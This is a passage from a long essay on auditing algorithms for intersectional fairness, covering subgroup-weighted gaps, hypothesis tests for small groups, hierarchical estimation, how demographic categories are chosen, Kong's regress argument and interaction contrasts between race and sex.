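The weight can also discourage developers from collecting more data about minorities. Suppose an audit covers 980 people for whom a system is 90% accurate and 20 people from a minority for whom it is 60% accurate. The minority's weighted gap is about 0.006, which passes with a tolerance of 0.01. The developer then adds another 180 members of the minority, for whom the system is also 60% accurate. The minority is now 17% of the data and its weighted gap is about 0.042, so the system fails even though it has not changed.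 An auditor could avoid this by taking each group's share from a census instead of the audit data, but very small groups would still be exempt.

Kearns and colleagues thought the weight was needed to estimate the gaps reliably. They proved that if the dataset is large enough overall, the weighted gaps in the data will be close to the true ones for every group at once. The amount of data needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of attributes, even though the number of subgroups grows exponentially.

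Weighting a group's gap by its share of the dataset shrinks the uncertainty along with the gap. For a group of 30 in a dataset of 1,000, a margin of error of 0.14 becomes 0.03 × 0.14 ≈ 0.004. The weighted gap helps an auditor estimate roughly how many decisions a disparity affects, but not how the system treats those 30 people, because the estimate of their own rate is as uncertain as before.

### The optimist and the pessimist

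Himmelreich and colleagues sketch an alternative based on hypothesis tests, which apply the same standard to every group and account for the group's size when weighing the evidence. In the "optimist" version, a system is presumed fair to a group and fails only if the data are strong evidence that it is unfair. In the "pessimist" version, the system is presumed unfair and passes only if the data are strong evidence that it is fair.

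Suppose fairness requires an accuracy of at least 0.70, and the system is right about 18 of the 30 people in a subgroup, an accuracy of 0.60. If its true accuracy were exactly 0.70, it would get 18 or fewer right about 16% of the time. Strong evidence that the system falls short usually requires a probability below 5%, so the optimist passes it. The pessimist does not, because passing would require evidence that the true accuracy is above 0.70, and a measured accuracy of 0.60 provides none.

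With 30 people and a 5% cutoff, the two tests give these results:

| Correct out of 30 | Optimist | Pessimist |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 or fewer | Fail | Fail |
| 17 to 25 | Pass | Fail |
| 26 or more | Pass | Pass |

The tests give different results whenever the measured accuracy is between 0.57 and 0.83. With 1,000 people, they would differ only between about 0.68 and 0.72, so the choice of test matters most for small groups.

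The choice also determines who bears the burden of proof. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that a presumption of compliance puts the burden on the auditor or regulator, while a presumption of non-compliance puts it on the company that provides the system. The optimist therefore leaves a small group to prove its mistreatment, much as a plaintiff must prove disparate impact under Title VII, while the pessimist requires the developer to prove that the group is treated well.

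The pessimist seems to fit the three requirements better. Small groups keep their protection, and a developer with a good system has a reason to collect more data on them. Under the optimist, a developer with a bad system has a reason to avoid collecting that data.

But the pessimist also fails many good systems. A system with a true accuracy of 0.80 would get at least 26 of 30 people right only about a quarter of the time. It would need data on about 120 people to have an 80% chance of passing, and a developer may be unable to find that many for some subgroups. Even being right about all six Hispanic women over 80 in the diabetes data would not be enough to pass, because a system with an accuracy of 0.70 would do that 12% of the time. A regulator that required a pass for each of 2,592 subgroups would probably be banning the system.

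Testing many small groups can also produce false alarms. If a model's true accuracy were exactly 0.70 for each of 2,592 subgroups, and auditors tested 30 people in each, about 100 subgroups would fail by chance. Auditors can correct for this by requiring stronger evidence for each group, but that makes real harm to a small group even harder to detect.

A third verdict would be more accurate in many of these cases. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) recommends equivalence testing, in which a firm must show that a gap lies within a tolerance set by the regulator. If the margin of error is too wide to show whether the gap is within the tolerance, the verdict is "Insufficient Information", and the auditor collects more data before closing the audit. The subgroup of 30 would get this verdict, because its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.75.

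*Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) offers separate procedures for certifying violations and for screening for possible ones. The certification procedure keeps false accusations rare, while the screening procedure is designed to miss as few violations as possible. This seems sensible, since penalising a company should require stronger evidence than investigating it.

### Groups too small to test

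*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) works out how small a group can be before a test becomes useless. Its method compares a subgroup's selection rate with everyone else's. It uses a standard large-sample test if the subgroup and everyone else each include at least 30 selected and 30 rejected people. Otherwise it uses a Bayesian test, which starts from an assumption about which selection rates are likely and updates it with the data. In both tests, the default assumption is that there is no disparity.

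If a program rejects half of all applicants, the test detects a disadvantage in a subgroup of 10 only when at least 9 are rejected. If the program rejects 90%, the test can't detect a disadvantage in a subgroup smaller than 35, even if every member is rejected. If 35 people each had the same 10% chance of acceptance as everyone else, all of them would be rejected about 2.5% of the time, which is roughly the test's cutoff. An employer who interviews one applicant in ten could therefore reject all 34 Black women who applied without failing the test.

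The Bayesian test makes this slightly worse because, by default, it starts from the assumption that every selection rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely, which is a poor guess for a program that selects 10% of people. If the program selects none of 10 people in a subgroup, the test estimates their selection rate at 1 in 12, or about 8%, so the subgroup appears to be doing almost as well as everyone else.

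Ferrara and colleagues compared their significance test with a fixed limit of 0.1 on the gap in selection rates, using 20 random splits of each dataset. For one small subgroup in COMPAS, the gap exceeded the fixed limit in about half of the splits, but their test never found a violation. For a large subgroup in Adult, the test detected a gap that was below the limit. The COMPAS result shows how unreliable a fixed limit can be for small groups. The Adult result is less clearly an advantage for the test, because with enough data a significance test can detect a gap too small to matter.

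Moore could not ask Hughes Helicopters to repeat its promotion decisions with more Black women, but an auditor with access to a hiring program can run it on thousands of test résumés. This greatly reduces the uncertainty about selection rates, provided the résumés resemble those of real applicants from the subgroup. Testing this way doesn't help much with accuracy or error rates, because nobody knows how an invented applicant would have performed.

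### Borrowing from related groups

When more data are unavailable, an auditor can use information about other groups to improve the estimate for a small one. A simple version, which *MESD* (2026) uses to compare how stable a model's explanations are across subgroups, moves each estimate towards the overall average:

adjusted estimate = w × subgroup's average + (1 − w) × overall average

w = n ÷ (n + λ)

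Here n is the subgroup's size, and λ controls the strength of the adjustment. Suppose overall accuracy is 0.80, a subgroup's measured accuracy is 0.60 and λ is 30. The adjusted estimate is 0.70 if the subgroup has 30 people and 0.77 if it has 5.

This usually reduces error if the subgroup is similar to everyone else. With a true accuracy of 0.75 and 30 people, the typical error falls from 0.08 to 0.05. But if the system's true accuracy for the subgroup is only 0.50, the typical error rises from 0.09 to 0.16, and the adjusted estimate makes the system look much fairer than it is, so an auditor could miss the kind of disparity they most need to find.

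A better approach is to borrow from groups that share some of the subgroup's attributes. Foulds and colleagues propose a hierarchical model, which for Black women would be

log-odds of selection = baseline + effect of being Black + effect of being a woman + deviation for Black women

The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of selection divided by the chance of rejection. The model estimates the effects of race and sex from everyone in the data, and uses the subgroups to estimate how large deviations tend to be. If the data include many Black women, their own outcomes largely determine the estimate for them, but if there are only a few, their estimated deviation stays close to zero unless their outcomes are extreme.

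The model therefore predicts outcomes for Black women from the separate effects of race and sex until there is enough evidence to the contrary. Crenshaw argued that these effects often do not explain what happens to Black women. In the screening example, the program selected white men and white women at the same rate and Black men at the highest rate. With only a few Black women in the data, the model would predict a selection rate for them close to that of Black men, when the program actually selected them less than half as often.

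The hierarchical model's measured benefits are modest. Foulds and colleagues tested how well different models predicted outcomes within each subgroup, using a score for which 0 is perfect. On a tenth of the Adult training data, the hierarchical model scored −0.438 and raw frequencies scored −0.458. On all of it, the scores were −0.432 and −0.437. The differences on COMPAS were smaller than 0.005, and a neural network did slightly better than the hierarchical model in all four comparisons.

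Herlihy and colleagues use a similar regression, which includes a term for every full combination of attributes and penalises large coefficients. With enough data, it can reproduce the estimate an auditor would get from the subgroup's data alone. They report that it was considerably more accurate than estimating each subgroup separately, especially for small subgroups.

Developers can also check whether borrowing from other groups is justified. *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning* (2022) compares models trained on different subgroups to see whether data on one group help to predict outcomes for another. In two of its three datasets, Black women differed enough from other groups that a model trained on too few of them might perform worse for them. The paper then examines whether a model could learn the pattern from groups that share one attribute with them, such as white women and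 Black men. If it could, borrowing from those groups would be reasonable. However, this check also needs data on a fair number of Black women.

### Training only on gaps that pass a test

Uncertainty also affects attempts to fix a model. A developer who penalises every gap in the training data will lose some of the model's accuracy by correcting gaps that are only noise. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) tries to prevent this with a training method called SAFER, which mainly penalises the part of a gap that sampling error cannot explain. If a subgroup's gap is 0.25 and could plausibly be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.35, the paper's fairness measure counts it as 0.15. If the range includes zero, the measure counts the gap as zero. SAFER approximates this rule during training.

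The paper compares SAFER with an ordinary penalty on five datasets. The table gives each method's lowest prediction error (log loss) among the settings that at least halved the measured unfairness:

| Dataset | SAFER | Ordinary penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adult | 0.383 | 0.411 |
| COMPAS | 0.625 | 0.634 |
| German Credit | 0.535 | 0.536 |
| Taiwan Credit | 0.448 | 0.453 |
| US public health insurance | 0.520 | 0.522 |

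(On COMPAS, the ordinary penalty narrowly missed the target for unfairness.)

SAFER's advantage was largest on Adult, where the training data had an average of only five relevant people per subgroup. On German Credit, the unconstrained model had hardly any gaps that passed a significance test. SAFER's predictions there were almost as accurate as that model's, but a version without the significance threshold eventually did no better than predicting a 50% chance for everyone.

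Ordinary penalties can mislead developers. In a test on artificial data, the penalty at one setting narrowed the average gap for small groups by 0.090 on the training data but by only 0.037 on new people. More than half of the apparent improvement therefore came from fitting the particular people in the training sample.

The comparison favours SAFER in one respect, because the fairness measure ignores the same uncertain gaps that SAFER mostly ignores in training. A model could score perfectly on this measure and still be unfair to every small group. In the artificial data, a test detected a true gap of 0.15 in about 95% of runs when the group had 120 relevant members, but in only about 9% when it had 5. SAFER protects accuracy by making little correction for small groups until the evidence is strong, so it has the same weakness as the optimist.

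*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* acknowledges this and recommends treating groups too small for a significance test as unresolved rather than fair. For these groups, it suggests looking at other evidence, including the features the system uses, how a protected attribute could affect the outcome, and documented practice.

Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, also argues that testing outcomes is not enough. A model might favour a group on one feature and penalise it on another, so that the two effects cancel out in the selection rate. One of the thesis's methods trains a second model to predict people's protected attributes from explanations of the first model's decisions. If its predictions are better than chance, the first model is treating the groups differently. This method can detect unfairness that selection rates miss, but it also needs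 enough people from each group in the second model's training data.

Evidence of a documented practice does not depend on sample size in the same way. The *DeGraffenreid* plaintiffs could point to such evidence in GM's hiring history. An auditor who finds that a hiring program deducts points for membership in a Black women's professional association can object to it without a sample of 35 rejected applicants.

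## Who chooses the categories, and who does not fit them

A larger sample improves an auditor's estimates only for groups that somebody has recorded. Before anyone can calculate a selection rate for Black women, someone has to decide to record race and sex and choose which values to allow for each. These decisions can cause three problems. A person's category may be missing from the data. The category may exist but describe the person badly. Or an auditor may treat categories as interchangeable and use a test designed to detect sexism to detect racism and ageism as well.

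### A category nobody recorded

In *Design Justice, A.I., and Escape from the Matrix of Domination* (2018), Costanza-Chock, a nonbinary, transgender design scholar, describes going through airport security in Detroit in June 2017. They had to pass through a millimetre wave scanner, which detects objects under clothing. The security agent looked at each traveller and pressed a blue button for a boy or a pink one for a girl. Costanza-Chock explains in *Designing AI with Justice* (Public Books) that the software then compared the scan with a statistical model of an average male or female body and highlighted anything that differed.

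When airport agents pressed "female" on the body scanner, as they usually did, it highlighted Costanza-Chock's groin. When they pressed "male", it highlighted Costanza-Chock's chest. According to MIT News, the machine nearly always flagged them. Costanza-Chock (2023) recounts in *#TravelingWhileTrans, Design Justice, and Escape from the Matrix of Domination* that agents then had to choose a gender again, because policy required an officer of the traveller's apparent gender to carry out the search.

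Kong uses this account to show the limits of parity tests. An auditor might want the scanner to have the same false alarm rate for every combination of race and gender, but the scanner's records would have no nonbinary travellers in them. Suppose 20,000 harmless travellers pass through, of whom 200 are nonbinary. The scanner wrongly flags 5% of the men and women and 90% of the nonbinary travellers, and agents press each button for half of the nonbinary travellers:

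| | Travellers | Wrongly flagged | False alarm rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recorded as male | 10,000 | 585 | 5.85% |
| Recorded as female | 10,000 | 585 | 5.85% |
| Nonbinary (not recorded) | 200 | 180 | 90% |

On its own records, the scanner has perfect parity. The auditor could not calculate the last row, or even tell that it was missing.

This problem differs from the one in *DeGraffenreid*. The plaintiffs there were Black women, so both of the court's categories described them, and the court could have solved the problem by combining the categories. Combining race with the scanner's two settings would produce "Black male" and "Black female", and a Black nonbinary traveller would still fit neither. Kong suspects that such a traveller would have had even more false alarms, because ProPublica had reported that the scanners also tended to flag Afros, braids and twists.

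An auditor could still measure the problem from outside by recruiting nonbinary volunteers, asking them how they identify and sending them through the scanner. But she would first have to suspect a problem. Kong's point is that this depends on people recognising nonbinary as a gender, and a statistic cannot produce that recognition.

A third button would not have fixed the scanner either, because agents would have had to guess who was nonbinary, and there is no typical nonbinary body for the software to use as a model. A scanner that could find objects without a setting for sex would have been better. Auditors need the category to detect the harm, even if the scanner can work without it.

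### A category that misdescribes people

People can also be recorded in a category that is wrong for them or too crude. Andrus and Villeneuve, in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*, point out that "race" in a dataset can mean several things: how people think of themselves, which box they tick on a form, what race strangers take them to be, or what race they believe strangers take them to be. Discrimination may depend on one of these while the dataset records another.

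Suppose 100 applicants tick "Native American" on a form, and an interviewer assumes 50 of them are white. The interviewer selects 25 of those 50 but only 10 of the other 50. An audit based on the form would report a selection rate of 35%, although the rate for people the interviewer saw as Native American was 20%. If a program selected applicants using only the forms, the ticked box would be the right thing to record. Andrus and Villeneuve therefore recommend working out how unequal treatment is likely to happen before deciding which version of race to collect.

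Many companies do not ask people about their race and guess it instead. A common method combines a person's surname and postcode with US census data. It can only produce the census's broad categories, so it puts Hmong and Japanese Americans in the same group, even if a system treats them differently.

Fairness software has often used even cruder categories. *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning* notes that IBM's AI Fairness 360 toolkit divided people into white and non-white for algorithms that could handle only two groups. It also reviewed 26 widely cited papers that proposed fairness algorithms. Only 16 of the algorithms could handle more than two groups, and only 7 of the 26 papers reported results for more than one attribute.

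An "Other" box does not solve the problem, because nobody knows in advance who will tick it. The race question in the 2000 US census had no Hispanic category, so many Hispanic people used "Other" instead. Of the people who chose "Other" as their race, 97% also said they were Hispanic.

### Categories treated as interchangeable

In the general formula for group fairness, G can stand for any group, so researchers can use the same code to check race, sex, age and disability. Wang (2025) argues in *Identities are not Interchangeable* that researchers rely too much on this general formula. The paper draws on research about discrimination from other fields, criticises two prominent benchmarks for language models and works through a case study, but reports no new experiment.

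One of the benchmarks takes 16 documented stereotypes, such as the idea that women should not work in science and engineering, and applies each to every group on its list. It therefore also tests whether a model's output agrees that Asian people should not work in science and engineering, which is close to the opposite of the usual stereotype. Rejecting a prejudice that hardly anyone holds could improve the model's score.

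The other benchmark tests whether models' decisions, which range from approving a loan to going on a date, vary with age, gender and race. A bank that considered an applicant's gender would be discriminating, but most people consider gender when they choose whom to date.

Wang also shows that classifications leave people out for different reasons. Dividing Americans into Black and white omits about 11% of them, and dividing them into men and women omits 1–2%. Counting a multiracial person in two racial groups might be informative, but counting a nonbinary person as both a man and a woman could be harmful, because the category is meant for people who are neither.

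Wang's case study is a chatbot that teaches introductory algebra. For gender, Wang suggests checking that the chatbot treats students the same. For race, identical treatment may be the wrong goal, since there is evidence that word problems suited to students' language and culture help them learn. For age, the chatbot has to be suitable for adolescents without talking down to adults. Learning ability probably matters most, and sexual orientation may not need checking. A single parity test for all of these attributes would miss most of the ways the chatbot could go wrong.

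A few chosen examples cannot show how common such mistakes are, though Wang does cite studies in which hate speech detectors built for a specific group or type of hatred worked better than general ones. But the examples are enough to support the paper's modest conclusion that researchers who apply a test for one attribute to another should justify it.

Adding "Black women" as a subgroup to a test designed for women is not enough to make the test intersectional. The test would detect a larger or smaller version of the harm it was designed to measure, but it could easily miss a different kind of harm, such as the jury instructions about chastity that Crenshaw described.

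### Kong's dilemma

Suppose an auditor avoids all these mistakes. She still has to decide how many attributes to combine, and Kong argues that there is no good answer. The target of the argument is the definition that most computer scientists use, on which a system is intersectionally fair if some statistic is equal across subgroups defined by combinations of protected attributes. The argument can be put as follows:

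1. An auditor who applies this definition must either compare all possible subgroups or choose some of them.
2. Comparing all possible subgroups means splitting groups until only individuals are left.
3. Parity between individuals is not a useful test for discrimination against groups such as women of color.
4. Any choice of subgroups is open to the charge that it is arbitrary, which was the fault of testing race and sex separately.
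5. So the definition is either useless or repeats the mistake it was meant to correct.

Kong gives the example of a company that trains a hiring program on 25 years of applications to predict who will stay four years and earn a promotion. The company has rarely promoted Asian women, so the program gives them lower scores, and the company decides to require parity across race and gender. But the program may also score Asian men with work visas and East Coast degrees above Asian men with US citizenship and West Coast degrees, because more of the first group succeeded in the past. Does the second group need protection too, or is its poor record a coincidence?

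The first premise is true, though the choice need not be a list of groups. Someone using Kearns and colleagues' search chooses only the attributes and the type of rule.

Whether the second premise holds depends on how many attributes are combined. Combining race and sex will never isolate individuals in a large company, but adding age, disability, first language, university and visa status soon will. The definition gives no reason to stop adding attributes. Gasdaglis and Madva, in *Intersectionality as a Regulative Ideal*, observe that even the individual is not a natural stopping point, since the same woman may face different treatment when she is young or old, employed or unemployed.

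They also show how an employer could exploit the regress. Suppose twelve Asian American women sue over race-based sexual harassment. The employer could reply that no two of them suffered the same discrimination, because some are of Vietnamese heritage and others Chinese, some are middle-class and others working-class, and some are queer and others straight. A court refused to let Tommie Moore represent other women because it thought she differed from them, and under the employer's argument every plaintiff could represent only herself.

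The third premise is right, but partly for a reason Kong does not give. The selection rate of a group of one is 0 or 1, so exact parity would require the company to select everyone or no one. If parity means an equal probability of selection, the company would have to hold a lottery. A lottery would remove any bias against women of color from the selection, though Kong doubts that a measure blind to race and gender would help them. But the company could no longer consider who was able to do the job. Equal error rates would be just as demanding, because the program would have to be right about everyone or wrong about everyone.

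The regress is a stronger objection to the metric than to intersectionality itself. Kong (2022), in *Intersectional Feminist Theory as a Non-Ideal Theory*, replies to critics who say intersectionality divides women into ever smaller groups. These critics imagine identities as beads on a string, each unaffected by the beads next to it. Kong argues that the meaning of being Asian instead changes with circumstances, such as the rise in anti-Asian racism during the COVID-19 pandemic or political alliances between Asian and Black feminists. Computer scientists cannot easily use this reply, because a dataset with one column for race and another for gender does store them as separate and fixed.

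The fourth premise is the weakest. Kong argues that any line between relevant and irrelevant subgroups is "susceptible to criticism that it is arbitrary", but a choice can attract criticism and still have good reasons. If an auditor checks race and sex but omits disability, her list is incomplete, but it is arbitrary only if she had no good reason for including the first two and omitting the third.

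The premise is more convincing against choosing only groups that are large enough to analyse or easy for an algorithm to find. A group may be small because of the discrimination an audit should detect. Before 1970, General Motors employed one Black woman at its St. Louis plant. An audit of the workforce that ignored small groups would have left out Black women because the company had not hired them.

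### How to justify a list

An auditor could stop the regress by checking only the attributes that the law protects, which makes sense if her job is to find out whether an employer is breaking the law. Kong answers that some attributes need protection before the law provides it. Protection for sexual orientation and gender identity is fairly new in both US and international law, and an audit based on earlier law would have left them out.

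Lists of legally protected attributes also differ between countries. Wang notes that India prohibits caste discrimination but has no specific protection for age, while South Africa protects HIV status and New Zealand protects political opinion. A hiring program could therefore pass an audit in one country and fail in another, even if it treated applicants the same way in both. An auditor has to check at least the attributes the law lists, but the law doesn't determine which attributes matter to fairness.

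Wang's own answer is to use history and context as well as law. On this view, the regress is serious only in the abstract, because an auditor who knows the setting will usually know which groups have faced discrimination there. Crenshaw, for example, compared only Black and white men and women, which left out many people but was what her argument required.

This approach deals with much of Kong's example. The company's record of rarely promoting Asian women is a good reason to check how the program treats them. West Coast graduates have no comparable history of discrimination, so an auditor could leave out university location and explain why. Visa status is harder to decide. The visa holders in the example did well, but it might still belong on the list because workers who depend on an employer for the right to stay in the country are in a weak position.

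History is a less reliable guide to people whom nobody counted, because records of discrimination mostly describe groups that the record keepers recognised. That is why nonbinary travellers were missing. It also matters who reads the history, since an employer that audits itself may find little reason in it to look closely at its own weak points.

Researchers can also choose categories by experiment. *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning* trained a baseline model and five fairness algorithms on US census data in which Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders formed one group, two groups or more than ten. In every case, it measured the largest gap in true positive rates between the most detailed groups. The most detailed labels did not always give the smallest gap. In predicting travel times to work, Kearns and colleagues' algorithm achieved the smallest gap, about 0.03, with only two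 groups. More detailed labels may have led the models to fit quirks of the smaller groups.

A similar experiment compared three ways of treating people who had ticked "Other": keeping them as a group, moving each to the racial group of the most similar person in the data, or leaving them out of training. Keeping them as a group often worked best for predicting employment, but no method was consistently best for predicting income.

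The paper concludes that developers should use both experiments and knowledge of the setting to choose labels for training, and should usually evaluate the result on the most detailed groups available. Separating the two decisions is useful because a developer can merge two groups in training when this improves predictions for both, and still check each group afterwards.

Experiments can show which labels help a model reach a goal, but only after someone has chosen the goal and collected the labels, so they cannot answer Kong's question. The experiment on Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders also left out any group with fewer than 300 people, or with fewer than 30 people with either outcome, so the smallest communities had no influence on the result.

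Gasdaglis and Madva offer a more fundamental reply. They agree that the regress is a serious problem if intersectionality is a general theory that every social category depends on every other. They instead propose treating intersectionality as a regulative ideal, an idea they adapt from Immanuel Kant. People who follow a regulative ideal look for something without assuming that they will find it. For example, a biologist who has grouped some animals as canines should look for differences among them, and will find dogs, wolves and coyotes, but she does not have to assume that every group can be divided forever.

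Their rule for intersectionality is to investigate as though any social category might help explain any other, in order to expose and fight injustice. The aim matters because a researcher can keep dividing categories without the work ever being intersectional. For example, someone could distinguish American whiteness from Australian and Scandinavian whiteness and never ask whether being white benefits men and women differently.

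An auditor who followed the rule would publish the groups she had checked and her reasons for choosing them. She would report that she had found no unfairness among those groups, rather than that the system was fair, and she would keep looking for other groups to check. This largely answers Kong's fourth premise, because a list that comes with reasons and is open to revision is not arbitrary just because it is incomplete.

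The formula requires parity "for all groups G", but the rule never establishes that the set of groups is complete, which is a problem for anyone who wanted a definition of fairness. A regulator who has to approve a hiring program by a deadline also needs to know when an auditor has checked enough groups. Gasdaglis and Madva say that this is an empirical question, since in some cases dividing the groups further will not change the results. But an auditor may see no difference in a small group only because she has too little data, so she would tend to stop too early for the people who are hardest to count.

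### Searching without a list

Some methods avoid choosing groups in advance by looking for people whom a system serves badly, whoever they are. A simple version works like this:

1. The auditor marks each case in which the system made a mistake.
2. She trains a second model to predict the mistakes from everything else in the data, or sorts similar people into clusters and compares their error rates.
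3. She describes the groups with the highest error rates and checks them on new data, in case they did badly by chance.

Multicalibration works in a related way when its collection includes groups that have nothing to do with protected attributes.

Such a search might have exposed the problem with the airport scanner. With the scans and a record of which alarms were false, the auditor could have found a cluster of people who set off the alarm on either setting, even if the data didn't include gender. This kind of search can also find problems that nobody would predict from law or history, such as a speech recogniser that fails for people who have just had dental surgery.

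But the method cannot show why a group matters. In Kong's example, it might return both Asian women and the West Coast graduates, without indicating that the result for Asian women reflects years of discrimination while the result for the graduates may be a coincidence. If the auditor ranked the groups by error rate alone, the graduates might come first. People may also not know that they belong to a group an algorithm has found, so they cannot easily complain together. Crenshaw wanted groups such as women of color to work as coalitions, which requires members to recognise one another.

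The method also depends on the data. It cannot find a group if nothing in the data distinguishes its members from everyone else.

Searching for groups automatically becomes more dangerous when developers use the results to replace people's own identities. *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning* discusses a proposal by Benthall and Haynes to find "race-like" categories by automatic clustering, which Hanna and colleagues criticised. The paper warns that an algorithm that regroups people could assign someone who identifies as nonbinary to a gender that is not theirs. It is safer to treat the groups an algorithm finds as leads for people who know the setting to investigate.

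### The cost of being counted

A nonbinary traveller who wanted the scanner's errors on the record would first have to tell someone that they were nonbinary. Most fairness metrics ask for this kind of disclosure, and it is riskier for some people than for others. Andrus and Villeneuve compare the three usual ways of collecting the information:

| | Main advantage | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
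| People describe themselves | Probably the most accurate, and people know what they have shared | Many decline to answer |
| Someone else labels them | Few gaps in the data | Less accurate, expensive, and people may not know |
| An algorithm guesses | Cheap, even for large datasets | Prone to error, and people may not know |

Once an organisation has the data, it may use them for another purpose. In 2019, the US government developed PATTERN, a tool that uses demographic data and criminal histories to estimate prisoners' risk of reoffending. In March 2020, the Bureau of Prisons was told to use it to help decide whom to move to home confinement during the pandemic, although the data were not meant for that. Other agencies may also want the data. A company could use a record of someone's country of birth and language to check its program for bias, but an immigration agency could use the same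 record to infer who is in the country without papers.

People who fear this may stop sharing information. Users of Grindr, a dating app for gay, bisexual and transgender people, became much less willing to share their HIV status after they learned that the company had passed it to analytics firms. If the people most at risk are also the most likely to withhold their details, an audit will be least accurate for them.

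Technical privacy safeguards help with some of this but can make an intersectional audit harder. K-anonymity merges or removes details until each person in the data looks the same as at least k − 1 others. The diabetes data include six Hispanic women over 80, and a requirement of k = 10 would force the auditor to merge them with another group, so their results could no longer be seen separately. Differential privacy usually works by adding random noise. An error of five people hardly matters in a count of 2,689 women, but it could make a count of six useless.

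These methods also give people no say in how an organisation uses the data. A company that holds the data can still choose the categories, the metric and the threshold, and then declare its system fair. Andrus and Villeneuve favour data trusts and cooperatives, in which people pool their information and decide together who may use it and for what. Some Indigenous tribes have gained some control over what membership means by leading their own data collection and rejecting definitions based on "blood quantum", or share of ancestry, that outsiders had imposed.

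It does not remove every risk, because information about some members of a group can reveal a lot about others who never agreed to share anything. Companies also have little reason to accept such arrangements without legal pressure.

Andrus and Villeneuve do not think every system needs more demographic data. Some systems may do more harm by being used at all than by having unequal error rates, and a debate over error rates could distract from that. Small studies and interviews can also reveal unequal treatment without a large database of sensitive details. Costanza-Chock showed without a dataset that a scanner with two settings could misread a body that matched neither, although one person's account could not show how many other travellers had the same problem.

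## Combined effects: sums, interactions and the but-for test

An auditor who finds that a program selects few Black women can ask what kind of disadvantage they face. It might be the sum of the penalties that white women and Black men face, or a disadvantage that neither group faces. Crenshaw wrote that the intersectional experience is "greater than the sum of racism and sexism", which sounds like a claim an auditor could check with arithmetic.

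Writers on intersectionality have disagreed about how racism and sexism combine. In 1969 Frances Beal described them as "double jeopardy" for Black women, which suggests addition. In 1988 Deborah King preferred "multiple jeopardy" because she thought the relationship was more like multiplication. In *The Metaphysics of Intersectionality Revisited*, Lawford-Smith and Phelan sort the early Black feminist literature into six kinds of claim, including claims about what oppression feels like, what the law misses and what explains male violence. They class "greater than the sum" as a claim about what oppression is.

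### The interaction contrast

The usual way to compare an outcome with a sum is the interaction contrast:

interaction contrast = Black women's rate − white women's rate − Black men's rate + white men's rate

For the program that screened 1,000 applicants, this is 0.25 − 0.50 − 0.60 + 0.50 = −0.35.

The calculation starts from white men, whose selection rate was 0.50. White women had the same rate, so being a woman made no difference among white applicants. Black men's rate was 0.10 higher. If the two effects added up, Black women's rate would be 0.50 + 0 + 0.10 = 0.60, but it was 0.25. This 0.35 shortfall is the interaction effect, the part of a subgroup's outcome that the separate effects of its attributes do not explain.

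The contrast does not show which subgroup is unusual. If the program had selected 85% of Black men and 50% of each other subgroup, the contrast would also be −0.35, even though Black women would have been selected at the same rate as white applicants. An auditor therefore also has to look at the four selection rates.

Testing whether two traits interact requires data on all four combinations of them. Kanubala and Valera (2025), in *On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness*, cite a study in which women with Turkish names got fewer interviews than women with German names, and fewer still if they wore a headscarf. They take this as harm that neither ethnicity nor religion explains separately. But the same pattern would appear if employers penalized Turkish names and headscarves separately. Telling the two explanations apart would require data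 on women with German names who wore headscarves.

Interactions are also harder to estimate than gaps, because the interaction contrast combines the sampling error of four rates rather than two. In the screening example, the 95% margin of error is about 0.10 for the gap between Black and white women and about 0.15 for the interaction contrast.

### Differences and ratios

Suppose another employer has these selection rates:

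| White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

White women and Black men each have a success rate 0.40 lower than white men's rate of 0.80. Subtracting both differences from 0.80 would leave Black women with a rate of zero. Their actual rate is 0.20, so the interaction contrast is +0.20, which means Black women do better than they would if the two effects simply added.

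In ratios, being a woman halves the selection rate, and so does being Black. Halving white men's rate of 0.80 twice gives 0.20, which is Black women's rate, so there is no interaction. Under either result, Black women are still a quarter as likely as white men to be selected.

The disagreement isn't peculiar to these numbers. Let w be white men's rate, and suppose that being a woman lowers it by s, being Black lowers it by r, and Black women lose exactly s + r. The contrast in differences is then zero. For the ratios to show no interaction either, this would have to hold:

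w × (w − s − r) = (w − s) × (w − r)

The right side is larger by s × r, so the two sides are equal only if s or r is zero. If race and sex each have an effect on their own, an auditor who finds no interaction on one scale will find one on the other.

A test for interaction based on differences in selection rates can miss even the total exclusion of one group. If an employer selects 50% of white men, 25% of white women, 25% of Black men and no Black women, the interaction contrast is 0 − 0.25 − 0.25 + 0.50 = 0.

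The auditor should therefore choose a scale before she sees the results, and have a reason for her choice. Ratios make sense when applicants pass through separate screening stages. Suppose one interviewer turns away half the women who would otherwise succeed, and a second turns away half the Black applicants who would otherwise succeed. The rates will be those in the table, and it would be odd to say that Black women had benefited from an interaction. Differences make more sense for counting the interviews a group has lost.

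Some interactions appear on every scale, including those where an effect reverses direction between groups. In the original screening example, being Black raised a man's chance of selection and lowered a woman's. On the ratio scale, Black women's selection rate was 0.42 times what the separate effects of race and sex predict.

### Can the metrics tell a sum from an interaction?

Kanubala and Valera tested whether metrics for combinations of attributes respond to interactions in particular. They think it matters for legal reasons. Someone who suffers separate race and sex discrimination can complain about each, whereas someone whose treatment depends on the combination may have no claim. They define four types of discrimination, using the interaction contrast and the overall gaps by sex and by race:

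| Type | Overall gaps | Interaction contrast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single-axis | By sex or by race | Zero |
| Multiple | By sex and by race | Zero |
| Intersectional | None | Not zero |
| Compounded | By sex and by race | Not zero |

They then generated five datasets of 10,000 invented loan applicants, one for each type and one without bias. Separate simulated coin flips determined each applicant's sex and race. Equations generated education, income, savings and the size and length of the loan, and a further equation determined who got the loan. Three coefficients introduced bias, one for sex, one for race and one for the combination.

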